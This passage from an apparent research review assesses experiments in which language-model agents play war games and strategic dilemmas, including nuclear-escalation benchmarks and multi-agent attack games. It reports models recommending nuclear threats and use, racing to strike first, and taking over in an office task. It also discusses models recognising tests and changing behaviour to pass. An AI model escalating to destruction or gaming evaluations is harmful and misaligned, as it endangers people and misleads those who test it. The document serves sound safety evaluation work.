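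Scoring by territory alone also makes the game zero-sum. Each side gains only what the other loses, so every outcome is efficient and the sides have nothing to gain from a settlement. The destroyed cities are part of the story but don't affect the score. A model that plays to win has little reason to make concessions, so its refusal is weaker evidence than it first appears.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses many separate scenarios instead of a long crisis, which yields far more data. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered about 9,500 versions of them five times each. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises one state and picks from five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

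The headline score is the share of answers that choose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use. It ranged from 8% for the model ERNIE to 23% for GLM, but it doesn't show how often a model chose nuclear use, the more serious option. GLM threatened nuclear force in 22% of its answers, so it chose use in about 1%. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but it also recommended no escalation most often, at 58%. Gemini's results resemble those of a bargaining agent that does well in nearly every episode and occasionally starts a ruinous fight.

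All five runs of the same prompt agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases, so a single answer from one of these models is very weak evidence of how it usually answers. The scenarios also contain no opponent who can reply, so they can show how readily a model recommends a dangerous step, but not whether two models would escalate together or settle.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) has agents play a very simple game against each other. In every round, each agent either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes are attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Each of four models played each version of the game 20 times.

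| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents who can send messages | 42.5% |

The game has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, although it is described in terms of war. The agents have nothing to divide and no threats to carry out, so the game can show them rushing to strike first but not failing to reach a bargain. The prompt ranks the outcomes without assigning them numbers. This avoids an arbitrary scale but leaves the severity of war unspecified, so "war" could stand for a price cut or an invasion.

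Much of the effect of adding a third agent could come from having one more potential attacker, even though Chupilkin also found more talk of vulnerability in the agents' reasoning. If two agents go to war 65% of the time and each decides independently, a third agent that is equally likely to attack would raise the rate to about 79%, or somewhat less if the models differ a lot, as these do.

The benefit of messages is odder, because an agent could read the other's message only from the next round onwards, and nearly all the wars began in the first round, with and without messages. The fall from 65% to 42.5% must therefore have come mostly from agents knowing that they would be able to talk. This makes it less surprising that messages helped here but caused crashes in GT-HarmBench, where each side read a specific promise that it could exploit.

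### How far to trust the results

A common complaint about such experiments is that the models are only playing a part. Payne's transcripts give this some support. Claude justified one escalation with the words "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now." It may have escalated because the role seemed to require it.

Cobben and colleagues used a language model to check 2,666 records of reasoning for signs that models recognised the scenarios as tests and changed their behaviour to pass. It flagged only 9. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down, and for half of the ten models only summaries of the reasoning were available. The way a scenario is presented clearly affects behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides defected in about 30% of cases when the models read a story and about 90% when they saw only a table of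 payoffs.

The better reply is that deployed agents also receive roles and instructions. If a company tells its system to be the aggressor in a negotiation, the danger is that the system will obey. On that reading, Payne's games are evidence about what models will do when their instructions push them towards conflict, but little evidence about what the same models would do with neutral instructions. The takeovers in *Worse Together* are harder to dismiss as acting, because those agents had an ordinary office task and nobody had mentioned a conflict.

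Payne's instructions push the models hard toward escalation. In one scenario, Payne tells them that whoever strikes first will probably survive and that hesitation means annihilation. In another, he tells them that all options must be considered when the alternative is the destruction of the regime. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently from one another under identical instructions, whichever country they led. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons.

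This shows that the prompts did not determine the outcome, but they may still have made every model more aggressive. They may also have contributed to GPT-5.2 becoming far more dangerous under a deadline. It won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, but the scenarios with deadlines also included the ones about imminent attack and the fall of the regime. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Chupilkin's games offer some independent support for an effect of deadlines, because the only change was to tell the agents when the game would end, and every game then ended in war.

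The small number of runs is a more serious problem for Payne than for the others. One deliberate all-out attack in 21 games is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well below 1% to 20%. Claude launched none in its 13 games, which rules out only rates above about 20%. The high rate of nuclear use is a more reliable finding, since nuclear weapons were used in almost every game. Jensen and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of answers, but repeated answers to 76 escalation scenarios don't amount to a large sample of crises.

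Most of the models are also old by now. Those in *Worse Together* are the most recent, while Payne's and most of those in GT-HarmBench belong to earlier generations. Cobben and colleagues found no steady relationship between a model's general ability and the joint outcomes it reached, so newer models can't be assumed to be safer or more aggressive. The exact percentages probably don't hold for current models, but the scores have the same flaws whichever model is playing, because a win rate doesn't show whether a city was ruined.

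### Which gaps these tests fill

These experiments fill some of the gaps left by average return. Payne's agents can cause destruction, though only within the story, and the records list threats, strikes and accidents separately, so readers can see threats that work as well as those that fail. Payne also paired models from three different companies. Most teams in the shared-resource experiments consist of copies of one model, so those experiments provide less evidence about how agents from rival developers would interact.

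The experiments mostly leave out effects on people outside the game. GT-HarmBench's stories include patients, voters and workers, but its payoffs cover only the two decision-makers. If two companies both allow manipulative political advertising, the score counts the damage to their reputations but not the effect on the election. *Worse Together* does better in its clinic scenario, where an agent has to cancel someone's routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient, and the booking counts as a success only if the displaced patient gets a new appointment. This harm is modest, but the same rule would work for larger ones.

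None of the experiments provides much evidence about disasters that happen once in thousands of encounters. The one with the most data collected single recommendations rather than interactions. Paliskara and colleagues ran thousands of episodes with real interaction, but nothing in them could score below zero. Payne ran only 21 simulated wars, and Chupilkin ran 320. Longer runs would be expensive. A single pass of Opus 5 teams through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* takes about 3.4 billion tokens (word fragments). Importance sampling or restarting a crisis from the moment of a threat would suit these simulations well, provided the researcher has the necessary access.

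Better scoring would take much less work. Payne has published the results of all 21 games, including every action and the state of both sides' forces. A researcher could use these results to count the destruction on both sides, separating attacks that a model chose from attacks that began as accidents. For GT-HarmBench, reporting the crash rate next to the accuracy would be enough.
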